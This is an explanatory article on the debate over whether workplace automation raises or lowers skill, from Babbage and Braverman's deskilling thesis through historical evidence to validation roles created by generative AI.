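# Does workplace automation raise or lower skill? The deskilling debate, from factory machinery to generative AI

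## What do upskilling and deskilling mean, and how is skill measured?

The deskilling debate is a dispute among economists and sociologists about whether new technology makes work more skilled or less. It goes back to nineteenth-century factory machinery, but its modern form dates from 1974, when the American writer Harry Braverman set out what is now called the deskilling thesis. He argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* that employers use machinery and management to move knowledge and control away from workers. *Studying the Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs* (Lewis, 1996) groups the opposing writers under the heading "upgrading". They expected technology to give workers more information and to draw more on their minds than on their bodies. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, has reopened the debate for office and professional work.

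Part of the disagreement is about what "deskilling" means. Skill is a worker's capability to perform tasks, and a task is a unit of work activity that produces output, such as reconciling an account. The skill of a job is the capability it demands. Upskilling is a rise in skill and deskilling is a fall, but people use "deskilling" for at least three different events, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

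### Jobs, the mix of jobs, and people

Deskilling can mean that a job comes to require less skill. Cashiers once had to know prices and work out change, but now they scan the goods, so the job demands less even though its title is the same. Deskilling can also mean that an economy shifts towards less demanding jobs without any single job changing, as when an engineering works closes and a parcel warehouse opens in the same town. Finally, it can mean that a person loses an ability or never acquires it. A driver who has used satellite navigation since the first day at work may never learn the streets, whatever the job formally requires.

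People's skills often differ widely from those their jobs require. In a 2005 survey of American workers, reported in *Job Skill Requirements* (Handel, 2020), about 31% said their jobs needed less education than they had. Handel therefore follows the job analysts' rule to "rate the job, not the person". Over time, though, the two influence each other. *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility* (Kohn and Schooler, 1978) used data on the same men over ten years and found effects in both directions between the complexity of a man's work and his intellectual flexibility. A job that requires less skill may therefore eventually leave its holder able to do less, but that is a separate claim that needs evidence about people.

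### Complexity and autonomy

Even for a single job, "more skilled" can mean two things, which the American sociologist Kenneth Spenner distinguished in the 1980s. Lewis quotes his definitions. Substantive complexity is "the level, scope, and integration of mental, interpersonal, and manipulative tasks" in a job. Autonomy-control is "the discretion available in a job to initiate and conclude action", and to control the content, manner and speed of the work. Spenner's later review, *Skill* (1990), described an emerging consensus around these two dimensions.

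Researchers agreed on the labels but differed over what they cover. The National Research Council's *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999) limits complexity to the thinking and analysis that a job needs, and treats the range of tasks and dealings with other people as separate dimensions. Spenner's definition includes all three. If a receptionist takes on post, room bookings and visitor badges, none of them difficult, the job has probably become more complex under Spenner's definition but not under the Council's.

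Complexity and autonomy can move in opposite directions because different decisions determine them. A bank might make its loan officers' work more complex by doubling the number of products they must understand, while reducing their autonomy by installing software that decides who gets a loan. Something similar seems to have happened across Britain. *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?*, by Davies, Felstead and colleagues, draws on the Skills and Employment Survey, which has questioned national samples of workers since 1986. It reports that about 46% of workers in 2024 said a person would now need a graduate-level qualification to get their job, up from 20% in the first survey. The survey also asks how much influence people have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and to what standard. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues,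 shows that the share of employees with significant discretion over these matters fell from 44% in 2012 to 34% in 2024.

The comparison is imperfect, since employers can ask for degrees without making the work harder. Davies and colleagues also found that the share of workers whose type of work needed more than six months' training was about the same in 2024 (33%) as in 1986 (32%), after a peak of 41% in 2006. Still, a fall of ten points in discretion is hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy simply follows complexity. Braverman's theory presumed that managers who reduce one also reduce the other. Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, complained that writers in this tradition had asserted the link without testing it.

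Lewis reports that J. Paul Grayson, after studying how technology affected Canadian workers' jobs, thought it a conceptual mistake to link autonomy with skill. The objection has some merit, since being allowed to make decisions differs from being able to make them well. But a job that leaves decisions to the worker usually needs someone capable of making them, and the deskilling thesis is about lost control as much as lost knowledge. It seems best to keep both dimensions and report them separately.

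### Measures of skill and their faults

Researchers cannot directly measure how much skill a job requires, so they have relied mainly on expert ratings, schooling, wages, workers' own reports and, more recently, job advertisements.

For decades the standard source of expert ratings was the US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991), or DOT, a catalogue that helped employment offices match people with jobs. Trained analysts visited workplaces, watched people work, interviewed them and their managers, and scored each occupation on its relation to data, people and things, and on the training and aptitudes it required. Handel credits the method with avoiding many of the problems that arise when workers describe themselves, but there were problems in how it was carried out. Cain, in *An Assessment of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, part of a National Academy of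 Sciences review, found that 67% of the workplaces in the available records were in manufacturing, compared with 8% nationally. In a sample of 307 titles, 64% rested either on a definition carried over from the previous edition or on fresh analysis of only one or two jobs. The scores for training time also correlated strongly with an occupation's social prestige, at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. This may be because prestige follows real demands, as Cain allows, or because the analysts were partly scoring prestige.

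The scoring has a further weakness that affects Spenner's scheme. Cain ran a factor analysis, a statistical search for a few underlying traits behind many correlated scores, and one trait, which Cain labelled substantive complexity, accounted for 49% of the variation that the scores shared. This supports treating complexity as a real and measurable property of work, but each occupation got all its scores from one analyst at one sitting. The scores may therefore agree partly because of what psychologists call the halo effect, the tendency of people who judge many things at once to make their judgements agree.

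The ratings also became outdated. Marini and Preston note in *Employer Validation of Changing Classifications in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles* that over 80% of the 12,761 job titles were last updated in 1977. The successor database, O\*NET, relies heavily on surveys of workers and sends no trained raters to workplaces. Many of its questions are vague. One asks what level of "estimating" a job needs on a scale from 1 to 7, with the size of furniture to be crated as an example near the bottom and the natural resources beneath the world's oceans near the top. Handel points out that nobody can say in concrete terms how a job at level 3 differs from one at level 4. The staff of O\*NET also do not aim to track change. They update occupations at different times and revise the occupational codes as they go.

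Data on years of schooling are easier to find, and censuses have long recorded them, but they describe the worker rather than the job. When a whole population stays in school longer, average education rises in every occupation. Handel found this among taxi drivers, whose work had changed little. Employers may also use a degree as a sign of persistence or good work habits. Asking what education a job *requires* is better, but the answers still mix the demands of the work with the preferences of whoever is hiring.

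Adler and Borys used wages to measure skill because wages reduce many kinds of skill to one number. They compared American manufacturing industries in 1980 and found that work in the more mechanised ones scored higher on some dimensions of skill and lower on others. They then weighted each dimension by how much it added to pay, after controlling for other influences, and found a slight upgrading overall. That result depends on the weights, and pay also reflects bargaining power, minimum wages and the proportion of women in an occupation, not all of which are easy to control for. In Handel's example, factory operatives' wages fall when their union collapses, so their jobs seem to drop out of the middle of the skill range even though the work is the same. Researchers also cannot use wages to measure skill when they are testing whether skill explains wages, because the argument would be circular.

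Researchers can measure skill by asking workers about their jobs, but the answers depend on how the questions are worded. In a 2015 American survey that Handel cites, 70% of respondents said that their job involved "complex tasks", including 67% of men without a college degree. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "complex" meant. In his own survey, Handel asked about specific activities instead, and the results were more modest. He found that 68% of workers used fractions, decimals or percentages at work, 22% used anything more advanced, and 5% used calculus. Even careful surveys can disagree. Davies and colleagues put the share of British workers with more qualifications than their job needs at about 35% in 2024, down from 39% in 2006. A survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the share in England at 37%, up seven points since 2012. Changes in how the OECD survey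 recorded qualifications may explain the conflict.

Since about 2010, researchers have also had databases of many millions of online job advertisements, which pick up new requirements, such as a programming language, sooner than surveys can. But advertisements partly reflect what employers hope for. In a database compiled by the firm Burning Glass, 65% of advertisements for administrative assistants asked for a university degree when only 19% of working administrative assistants had one. Online advertisements also overrepresent managers, professionals and technical workers, who made up about 60% of American postings but 38% of the workforce. Employers also leave out requirements they take for granted, so a missing requirement doesn't mean the job has none. Among 45 million advertisements for these higher-level jobs, 41% named no level of education.

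Better instruments would not settle every dispute, because scholars also disagree about what skill is. Lewis describes the sociologist Paul Attewell's classification of four schools of thought. Positivists treat skill as a quantity that an observer can measure. Ethnomethodologists, who study how people manage ordinary activity, hold that all human action is complex but that familiarity hides this, so experienced workers say there is "nothing to it". Followers of Max Weber emphasize that guilds and professions restrict entry, which makes their work seem more skilled and raises its pay. Marxists focus on the struggle between workers and management over who controls the work.

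### Content and composition

Suppose 80 out of 100 workers are in jobs with a skill rating of 4 and the other 20 are in jobs rated 8, for a mean of 4.8. New technology then lowers every job's rating by half a point. Over the same years, employers create more of the demanding jobs and fewer of the others, so the split becomes 60 to 40.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled jobs | 80 workers at 4.0 | 60 workers at 3.5 |
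| More skilled jobs | 20 workers at 8.0 | 40 workers at 7.5 |
| Mean rating | 4.8 | 5.1 |

Mean skill has risen by 0.3 even though each job became less skilled. The content effect, which is the change in what given jobs require, lowered the mean by 0.5. The composition effect, which is the change in how many people hold each job, raised it by 0.8, because a fifth of the workforce moved to jobs that score four points higher. In this economy, it is true both that work has been deskilled and that the workforce has moved into more skilled jobs.

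If the researcher has ratings from only the first year and applies them to both years, the mean appears to climb from 4.8 to 5.6. This hides the content effect, which was the only evidence of deskilling. Trend studies in the United States have a similar problem. Handel explains that they have had little choice but to apply DOT or O\*NET scores from a single year to many years of employment figures, so they capture shifts between occupations but almost no change within them. The finding that American work has grown more skilled therefore mostly reflects changes in composition, whereas Braverman's thesis is largely about content.

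Case studies of particular workplaces can observe the content of jobs, which is partly why they have tended to show sharper rises and falls in skill than national statistics, as Spenner (1983) noted in *Deciphering Prometheus*. But case studies can also mislead. *The upgrading and downgrading of occupations*, a critique of the deskilling thesis, argues that the boundary between neighbouring occupations can shift over time. If a firm gives its most capable secretaries the title of administrator, the remaining secretaries will look less skilled on average, though nobody's work has changed.

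### Jobs that consist of checking

A validation role is a job, or part of one, that consists mainly of checking, correcting or approving the output of an AI system. A translator who used to work from the original text may now correct a machine's draft, which is called post-editing. An accounts clerk may check invoices that software has already read and assigned to budgets, fix the ones it got wrong and approve the rest.

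Checking fits poorly into the older theories, which mostly began with a worker who makes something and a machine that takes over part of the making. A checker makes little but may still be responsible for all of the output. An observer sees someone reading and clicking, but noticing a mistake could take as much knowledge as doing the work from scratch. Checking is also hard to place on the DOT's scale for data, which runs from 6 (the simplest) to 0. It might count as "comparing" (judging readily observable characteristics against obvious standards), which is rated 6, or "analyzing" (examining and evaluating data), which is rated 2, depending on how easy the errors are to see. It is equally unclear whether checking is a routine task, meaning one that a person can do by following explicit rules. Matching an invoice to an order probably is, but deciding whether a translation has kept the author's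 irony is not.

A single validation role can also rate high on one dimension of skill and low on another. The clerk may make the final decision on every invoice but have no control over how many arrive in an hour. The translator's job may require as much knowledge of both languages as before, but a newcomer who only corrects drafts may never learn to translate well without a draft. If the job title remains "translator", a trend study that uses fixed skill scores for each occupation will record no change.

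## Why did Braverman and Bright expect machinery to take skill out of work?

The deskilling thesis starts from what employers pay for skill. In 1776 Adam Smith gave three reasons why a workshop makes more pins when each worker does a single step. Practice makes workers quicker, they lose no time moving between steps, and simple steps are easier to mechanise. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating machines, argued in 1832 that Smith had missed the most important saving. A craftsman who makes the whole pin must be skilled enough for the hardest step, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easy steps. By dividing the work, the employer can buy only as much of each grade of skill as the job needs.

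Suppose an article takes ten hours to make, and only two of those hours need a craftsman. If a craftsman paid $30 an hour does everything, the labour costs $300. If the craftsman does only those two hours, for $60, and workers paid $10 an hour do the other eight, for $80, the labour costs $140. The work still takes ten hours, so the saving comes entirely from lower wages. According to Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Babbage's own figures from English pin-making showed similarly that employing only all-round craftsmen would have more than doubled the cost of labour.

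No step in this example has become easier. Each hour of the craftsman's remaining job is harder, because the easy work is gone. But each article now needs only a fifth as much of a craftsman's time, and the other four-fifths of the hours go to jobs that require little skill. Braverman found the same pattern in an early description of American meatpacking. The packers had divided the work into more than thirty specialties at twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour. The 50-cent men did only the most delicate knife work on the hide or split the backbone with an axe.

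Employers could describe this arrangement as a sensible use of scarce skill. If there is enough demand, the craftsman can spend the eight hours saved on the difficult parts of four more articles, and no skilled work disappears. Braverman accepted that employers sometimes divided work for this reason, for example in wartime, but he thought the reason was mostly an excuse and that employers broke up all-round crafts wherever they found them.

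### Braverman's argument about control

Babbage's principle explains why an employer might divide a job, but not why managers would want to dictate how each worker does it. Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith and pipefitter, took his explanation from Karl Marx. An employer who hires someone for a day buys only their time, and how much work gets done depends on what the worker knows and is willing to do. Braverman argued that because employer and worker have opposing interests, the employer needs control over the work itself.

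Some early employers avoided the problem by paying for results. In nineteenth-century British coal mines, contractors called butties agreed to work a section of the mine and hired their own men, sometimes as many as 150. Such arrangements gave the owner a fixed price but no way to change how the work was done. Bringing workers into a factory under a foreman helped, but a foreman who knew less about cutting metal than the machinist could not say how long a cut should take.

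Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, tried to remove that disadvantage with a system called scientific management. In 1880, at the Midvale Steel Company, he began experiments on metal cutting that lasted 26 years. He identified twelve variables that affected each job, such as the angles of the tool and the diameter of the metal. He ran at least 30,000 tests and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination. Machinists then had to follow the resulting instructions instead of their own judgement.

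Braverman drew a general method from Taylor's writings. Managers collect what workers know and turn it into rules. They move the planning to an office, since Taylor held that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop". Then they tell each worker what to do, how to do it and how long it should take. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. Taylor also wrote that the system would not reach its full possibilities until almost all the machines were run by men "of smaller calibre and attainments", who were therefore cheaper to employ.

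Taylor's methods didn't need new machinery. For Braverman, machinery mattered because it gave managers a mechanical way to do what Taylor had done with instructions and discipline. On an assembly line, managers set the pace of work by setting the conveyor's speed. A more advanced machine can take all its instructions from elsewhere, so the worker beside it doesn't have to know how to control it. Braverman stressed that this was only a technical possibility. In his view, it led to deskilling because the machines' owners didn't operate them and arranged the work to suit themselves. He expected knowledge to collect among a small group of planners and engineers while most other jobs became simple.

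### The machinist and the tape

Braverman's most detailed example is the machine shop. About three-quarters of American metalworking production came in batches of fifty or fewer, too small to justify a single-purpose machine, so skilled machinists still did much of this work on general-purpose lathes and milling machines. Numerical control, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated in 1952 with US Air Force funding, offered a way to automate these small batches. A tape carries the instructions as numbers, and a control unit reads them, checks signals from the point where the tool meets the metal, and drives the machine. Someone in an office can prepare the tape, and the shop can keep it for the next order.

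Braverman accepted that numerical control made complex curves easier to cut and kept expensive machines cutting for more of the day. He also thought that machinists could prepare the tapes themselves, because they already had most of the knowledge required. But employers usually replaced the machinist with three people. A parts programmer worked from the engineering drawing and decided the speeds, the cutters and the depth of each cut. A second worker punched the tape, a job that took a few days to learn and paid little more than half a machinist's wage. An operator then ran the machine by following set routines. One company that replied to a University of Michigan survey reported that training someone to make the same parts cost about twelve times as much by conventional methods as under numerical control. Braverman took this to mean four months of training in place of four years.

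This is good evidence that the operator's job lost skill, but weaker evidence about the work as a whole. An article in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review*, which Braverman quotes, said that most of the machinist's functions had moved to the parts programmer and that skilled machinists often took the programming jobs. Braverman answered that lower-paid graduates of technical colleges were replacing them, but he gave no figures, and some of his evidence that programming had become easy came from an advertisement. The change he described had also barely begun. In 1968 at most 1% of the machine tools in industrial use had numerical control, although 20% of the new ones shipped that year did.

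In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble took up the idea that employers had a choice. He argued that numerical control had displaced a workable alternative called record-playback, in which a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements to repeat them later. With record-playback, the programme would have come from the machinist's skill. Noble attributed the choice of numerical control largely to military sponsorship and to managers' wish to move control off the shop floor. The existence of an alternative supports the claim that deskilling was not technically necessary, but it is harder to show why the alternative lost. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, which were slow and difficult to cut by hand, so it had a reason to prefer numerical control apart from any wish to control machinists.

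Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* points to a more hopeful side of the same argument. A single machine can now carry out every step that Smith's pin-makers divided among themselves. In principle, a group of workers could share the design, operation and repair of such a machine, so that none of them spent a lifetime on one function. Braverman thought capitalist employers would divide the work again anyway. His prediction is therefore about how employers use machines, and it could fail in a workplace where someone else decides how to use them.

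### Bright's seventeen levels

James Bright of Harvard Business School reached a similar conclusion sixteen years before Braverman, without any theory of class conflict. Bright wanted to know what automation meant for managers. For *Automation and Management* (1958), he studied thirteen of the most advanced production systems of the time, including a Ford engine plant in Cleveland, a bakery, an oil refinery, a fertiliser works and a small coal mine. Braverman relied heavily on this study and quotes Bright as "startled" to find much less upgrading of skills than people generally assumed.

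Bright graded each operation in a plant on a seventeen-level scale of mechanisation, from bare hands at level 1 to machines that anticipate what is needed and adjust themselves. He then considered what each level required of the operator. Braverman summarises the results in four groups.

| Levels | How the work is controlled | Skill the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The worker controls it, by hand or with hand or power tools | Rises |
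| 5 to 8 | The machine guides the action but still depends on the worker | Some kinds rise, but the total falls |
| 9 to 11 | The machine can at least signal what it needs | Most kinds fall |
| 12 to 17 | The machine changes its own action | Falls sharply, in some respects to nothing |

In Bright's example, a metalworker using a file needs manual skill. A power tool that the worker still guides requires more skill, because the worker must also know how to adjust and direct it. At this stage the metalworker becomes a machinist. At levels 5 and 6, the machine guides the cut, and the operator mostly starts it, feeds it and inspects the results. At the highest levels, the machine inspects its own output and corrects itself, and the operator, if there still is one, becomes "a sort of watchman, a monitor". The skill required rises up to level 4 and then falls, a curve Bright called the "hump in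 skill requirements".

Bright's prediction depends on the level of machinery a workplace has reached, rather than on the employer's motives, as Braverman's does. Each advance transfers a function such as guiding, measuring or correcting to the machine, so the operator no longer needs the ability to do it. That could happen even if the employer was happy to pay for skill. Bright's explanation also allows for upgrading, since an industry that moves from hand tools to power tools should need more skilled operators.

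The curve is less precise than it looks. Bright called it a "suggested average experience" and acknowledged that complicated equipment could require more knowledge to adjust, although he thought the reverse was more common. He presented his conclusions to about three thousand people at industrial meetings and reported few strong objections, except about maintenance. These audiences knew their factories well, but managers may overlook what operators know. The low skill at the top of the scale also follows partly from Bright's definition of a truly automatic machine as one that needs no human help in *normal* operation. That definition doesn't settle how much the watchman must know when something goes wrong, which later case studies of people who monitor machines examined.

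Many firms set wages through job evaluation, which scores the demands of different jobs. Unterberger, in *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, quotes Bright's warning that a fair evaluation would often rate the automated job as "worth less than the former job". Bright also thought that employers were asking for more education than automated work needed, and that this would raise labour costs and cause resentment.

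### Maintenance workers and dial-watchers

Bright also checked whether the skill had moved from the operators to the people who repaired the machines, and found that it had only to a limited extent. He saw no evidence that tinsmiths, pipefitters, welders or carpenters needed more skill. Hydraulic and pneumatic repairers needed some extra training, and a significant proportion of electricians needed a lot. But in one plant with a maintenance crew of seven hundred, only eighty were electricians, and the plant engineer needed just three or four people per shift who could repair electronics. Bright estimated that about 10% of the electricians, or 1% of the whole maintenance force, needed the new skill.

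Automation also did not always require a larger maintenance force. Some of Bright's plants increased theirs substantially, but others had less equipment to repair, even though it was more complex. At the most automatic small refinery in the United States, maintenance workers made up 21% of the workforce in 1954, compared with 50 to 60% at conventional refineries. Two large manufacturers of parts kept the maintenance share of their workforces roughly steady through about twelve years of aggressive automation. Braverman added that repair work was itself becoming simpler, because a mechanic could replace a whole module without knowing which component had failed. These are selected plants, and a stable share can hide changes in what individual mechanics do. Still, these examples make it unlikely that new repair work generally offset the skill lost by operators.

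Chemical plants were a harder case for the deskilling thesis. Their operators did little physical work and spent their time reading instruments and keeping records, so some writers saw them as the skilled workers of the future. Joan Woodward, a British industrial sociologist, thought their skill was real but mental, since they had to take in a great deal of information and act on it continuously. In her view, firms paid them as semi-skilled workers because the usual classifications did not recognise this skill. Braverman replied that employers normally value mental skills above manual ones, so it was odd that they did not do so here. In June 1971 the best-paid class of American chemical operators earned less on average than the lowest-paid class of maintenance mechanics in the industry.

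The pay figures don't settle the matter, because Woodward argued that pay had failed to reflect skill. Training times are better evidence. Braverman reports that training a good distiller at a coal-tar distillery in Lyons once took about six months. By 1949, after the plant had adopted a continuous process with more sensitive instruments, it took three weeks.

### Does cutting labour costs mean cutting skill?

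Braverman assumed that employers who want cheaper labour will want less skilled labour. But an employer can also save money by hiring fewer people, which can raise or lower the average skill of the remaining work. Suppose the employer in the earlier example, who now pays $140 per article, can choose between two machines. One does the eight easy hours, which saves $80 and leaves only the craftsman, so average skill rises. The other does the two difficult hours, which saves $60 and leaves only the low-paid workers, so average skill falls. If the machines cost the same, an employer who cares only about money will buy the first, because a difficult hour costs three times as much as an easy one but there are four times as many easy hours.

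In *Internal Labor Markets and Manpower Analysis* (1971), which drew on interviews with the people who designed production systems, the economists Michael Piore and Peter Doeringer found that engineers did think mainly about numbers of workers. According to *The Process of Occupational Sex-Typing*, a study of British clerical work, these engineers judged an innovation by how far it would reduce the workforce. They did not forecast what type of labour the new equipment would need, and they calculated labour costs using the same base wage for skilled and unskilled workers. They therefore could not have chosen a design because their calculations showed that its operators would earn lower wages.

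The study of clerical work concludes that automation should not consistently raise or lower skill. Eliminating jobs at the bottom of a firm raises the average skill of those that remain, and eliminating jobs at the top lowers it. Because simple, repetitive jobs are easier to mechanise, average skill may tend to rise slightly. But this effect comes from a change in the mix of jobs, so the argument counts more against Braverman's account of motives than against his description of what happened to machinists.

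Braverman's defenders could reply that engineers would hardly mention cheap labour in an interview if, as he wrote, they had "so internalized" the aim of using cheaper operators that it seemed to them a scientific necessity. But this reply is difficult to test, because interviews would support it whether or not engineers mentioned cheap labour. It also fits badly with the single base wage, since engineers who had absorbed a preference for cheap operators would presumably have counted how much cheaper they were.

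A better defence is that deskilling can happen after the engineers have finished. The machine-tool designers made it possible to separate programming from operating, but managers decided whether to give both jobs to a machinist. Piore and Doeringer's interviews were about how designers estimated profitability, and contain little evidence about who staffed the machines later. They also don't test whether managers wanted control for its own sake, which was Braverman's starting point.

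Employers could also want more skilled workers because production methods keep changing. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, argues that Marx may have expected skill to rise in the long run, with episodes of deskilling along the way. Modern industry keeps altering its methods, so it needs people who can move between tasks, and this need encourages investment in education even under capitalism. Adler concedes that Marx thought capitalist firms would get much of their flexibility by dismissing some workers and hiring others. Even so, an employer who trains a worker for one narrow task saves money only until the task changes, and may spend more over several years.

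Control doesn't necessarily require deskilling either. In 1977 Andrew Friedman, a critic of Braverman, objected that Taylorism was only one strategy available to managers. A firm might instead give trusted workers discretion in return for their cooperation. Satomi Mikamoto responds to Friedman in a 2026 special issue of the journal New Proposals on Braverman. She argues that critics have focused on Taylor's close supervision and missed the central point, that employers take over workers' knowledge. In her reading, Braverman's thesis doesn't require workers' skills to end up uniformly low.

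This makes the thesis easier to defend against figures that show average skill rising, but it changes what the thesis claims. If an employer acquires a brewer's knowledge while the brewer keeps it, the employer gains power without the brewer losing any ability. To show that work has been deskilled, a researcher would still need evidence that the brewer's job now demands less or that new brewers learn less. National surveys that tested Braverman's thesis looked mainly for such changes in what jobs demand.

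Mikamoto also argues that AI changes how workers' knowledge gets transferred. Taylor needed managers to study workers and extract their knowledge, and workers could resist. An AI system can learn from records that production generates anyway, so the transfer may no longer need a manager. It can also take over the planning that Taylor assigned to managers. At Nichirei Foods, a Japanese frozen food producer, a system built with Hitachi uses past production plans to decide where to place staff, a task experts previously did from experience. This would extend Braverman's argument to the planners, who he expected would keep much of the knowledge.

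Her other main example is less convincing. Training a professional brewer usually takes ten years or more, and the Japanese brewing company Kirin developed an AI system to plan production using its skilled workers' know-how. It obtained some of this by interviewing them at each factory, much as Taylor's managers might have done. Kirin therefore still needed people to collect the knowledge and brewers to share it.

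## Did the record of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries show deskilling?

In the 1890s the US Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor to investigate how machinery had changed the productivity of labour. The resulting study, Hand and Machine Labor (1899), is probably the most direct comparison of craft and factory work that historians have. Government agents visited factories with the most modern methods and recorded every operation in making a precisely defined product, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade calf shoes, along with each worker's job title and time. They then collected records of the same article being made by hand. About a quarter of these came from rural workshops, and the rest came from employers or workmen who had once made the article that way. One record went back to 1813.

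In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode analysed 550 of these products. They matched 4,398 operations that appeared in both methods, such as cutting out sock linings, and used job titles to judge the skill of the workers who did them. Skilled manual workers needed long training or an apprenticeship, while semi-skilled operatives needed little or no training. The table gives the average share of an operation's working time that went to skilled manual workers.

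| Matched operations | By hand | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Factory used powered machinery | 44% | 8% |
| Factory used no power | 42% | 18% |
| All | 43% | 12% |

Semi-skilled operatives took over most of this work. In 36% of the operations, factories relied more heavily on less skilled workers than hand producers had, and most of these operations no longer used any skilled workers.

Braverman would have expected this result, but powered machinery explains only a small part of it. The skilled share also fell steeply in operations where the factory used no power. Comparing powered and unpowered operations could mislead, because owners chose what to mechanise. Atack and colleagues therefore gave an expert in the history of technology a list of verbs describing the hand operations, such as "cutting", "sewing" and "overseeing". Without seeing what the factories had done, the expert judged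 which activities it was possible to mechanise by 1900. These judgements help predict where factories used power but don't depend on owners' decisions. By this method, power made an operation about 10 percentage points more likely to lose skill. Since 55% of the factory operations used power, machinery accounts for about 5.6 of the 36 points, or 16% of the deskilling.

The division of labour seems to have mattered more than power. The average hand worker did 49% of the operations that went into a product, compared with 9% for the average factory worker. When Atack and colleagues included this difference in their estimate, it accounted for about 46% of the deskilling and power for 8%. They don't claim that this second result is causal, because they couldn't separate the division of labour from the owners' other choices. Even so, the result fits Babbage's principle better than it fits Bright's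 scale of mechanisation.

The study probably overstates what happened in manufacturing as a whole, because the agents chose the most advanced factories. It also classifies a "machine hand" as semi-skilled regardless of how much skill the machine required, and it omits operations that existed only in factories. Atack and colleagues cite broader figures from the economists Lawrence Katz and Robert Margo. Between 1850 and 1910, the skilled manual share of American manufacturing jobs fell by 17 percentage points, while the share of operatives and labourers rose by only 7. The other ten points presumably went to white-collar workers, whose work the study also omits.

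*Human Capital Formation from Occupations* (de Pleijt and Weisdorf, 2015) classified over 30,000 men in 26 English parishes by the occupations that clergy recorded at marriages, baptisms and burials. The unskilled share rose from 20% in the late sixteenth century to 39% in the early nineteenth, with most of the increase after 1700. Joiners, wrights and others who could build machines became slightly more common, but not enough to offset the decline of weavers, tanners and smiths.

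Only 13% of the men in the parish records had a recorded occupation in the first fifty years, compared with 69% in the last fifty. If the clergy at first noted only the more distinguished occupations, the workforce would appear to lose skill as the records improved. But De Pleijt and Weisdorf found the same trend when they used only years in which at least 95% of men had a recorded occupation, so better record-keeping is unlikely to explain all of it. Part of the increase in unskilled work came from farming, where hired labourers on larger holdings replaced smallholders, so the parish figures don't show how much of the increase came from machinery.

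Some historians have also treated the slow growth of literacy as a sign that industrial England needed less skill. They inferred literacy mainly from whether people signed the marriage register. Henderson (2024), in *The expansion of basic education during ‘deskilling’ technological change*, argues that signatures probably underestimate the education of people in industrial districts. Even an accurate measure of literacy would not show whether people's jobs used it.

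### When machinery began to need educated workers

Industries with more machinery had employed less skilled people than other industries, but in the early twentieth century they began to employ more skilled people. This suggests that machinery did not always replace skilled workers with unskilled ones. Goldin and Katz, in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, explain the change by dividing manufacturing into two kinds of work. Skilled workers install and maintain the machines, and less skilled workers use them to make the product. A new technology raises the relative demand for skill if it reduces the number of less skilled workers by a larger proportion than the number of skilled workers.

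The move from craft workshops to factories, which they date mainly to the 1830s to 1880s, brought in large numbers of operatives and so lowered the relative demand for skill. From the 1890s, continuous-process and batch methods raised it. In a cigarette or paper machine, raw material goes in and the finished product comes out, with few people in between. If a factory employs 5 mechanics and 95 operatives, and a continuous process makes the same output with 10 mechanics and 20 operatives, the skilled share rises from 5% to 33%, although neither job has changed. Electric hoists and conveyors added to this effect by replacing labourers who had carried materials by hand.

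Goldin and Katz tested the idea on American industries between 1909 and 1940. Industries with more capital per worker, and with more of their power from purchased electricity, paid their production workers more. These industries also employed better-educated manual workers in 1940, the first year with national data on education by industry. Between 1909 and 1919, white-collar workers' share of pay tended to rise more in industries where capital per worker grew more. Jeanne Lafortune, Ethan Lewis and José Tessada used changes in immigration to estimate how capital affected demand for labour. According to Atack and colleagues, they found that capital complemented less-skilled labour before 1890 and skilled labour afterwards.

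This is good evidence that demand for educated workers rose, but it doesn't show that craft skills recovered. Kunst (2019), in *Deskilling among manufacturing production workers*, points out that Goldin and Katz's data do not separate craftsmen from other production workers. Atack and colleagues report that the economist Rowena Gray linked electrification to a marked fall in demand for manual jobs that relied on dexterity. Electric power could therefore have made mechanics and clerks more valuable while reducing the value of manual skill.

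### Three positions on the twentieth century

By the 1960s some sociologists expected skill to keep rising. Daniel Bell accepted that new technology reduced traditional craft skills but thought it required more understanding from workers. In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), Robert Blauner argued that assembly lines took skill and responsibility out of work, but predicted that continuous-process plants such as chemical works would restore them, because operators there looked after a whole process. His prediction is almost the opposite of Bright's curve, on which skill first rises with mechanisation and then falls.

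Braverman's followers rejected both forms of optimism. Some accepted that technicians and engineers might gain skill while most workers lost it, which would divide the workforce more sharply. A third group of writers, sometimes called contextualists, thought there was no general trend. In their view, the same machine could have different effects in different firms or countries, because managers had considerable freedom in how they used it and local customs affected which jobs people called skilled.

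The contextualist position is the hardest to test because mixed results always fit it. The other two make clearer predictions, which researchers could check against national statistics and the history of particular occupations.

### Clerks before and after the office machine

Office work was an important case for Braverman's followers. They argued that the nineteenth-century clerk, a trusted assistant who could expect to become a manager, had turned into a machine operator. *The Deskilling Controversy* (Attewell, 1987) disputed their claim that capitalism was making the working class ever less skilled, on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds. It used the computerisation of clerical work to show weaknesses in their methods.

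The older history of clerks is a clear example of such a weakness. In *The Process of Occupational Sex-Typing*, the sociologist Samuel Cohn argues that the usual account compares the best Victorian office jobs with the worst modern ones. Much of the routine writing in Victorian offices went to copyists, temporary workers paid by the piece to copy letters and address receipts. In the records of the British Post Office, "clerk" meant anyone above a copyist and below a department director. Many of these clerks would now have titles such as accountant or administrator. A historian who follows only the word "clerk" will therefore see a loss of responsibility even if the office's overall mix of work has not changed.

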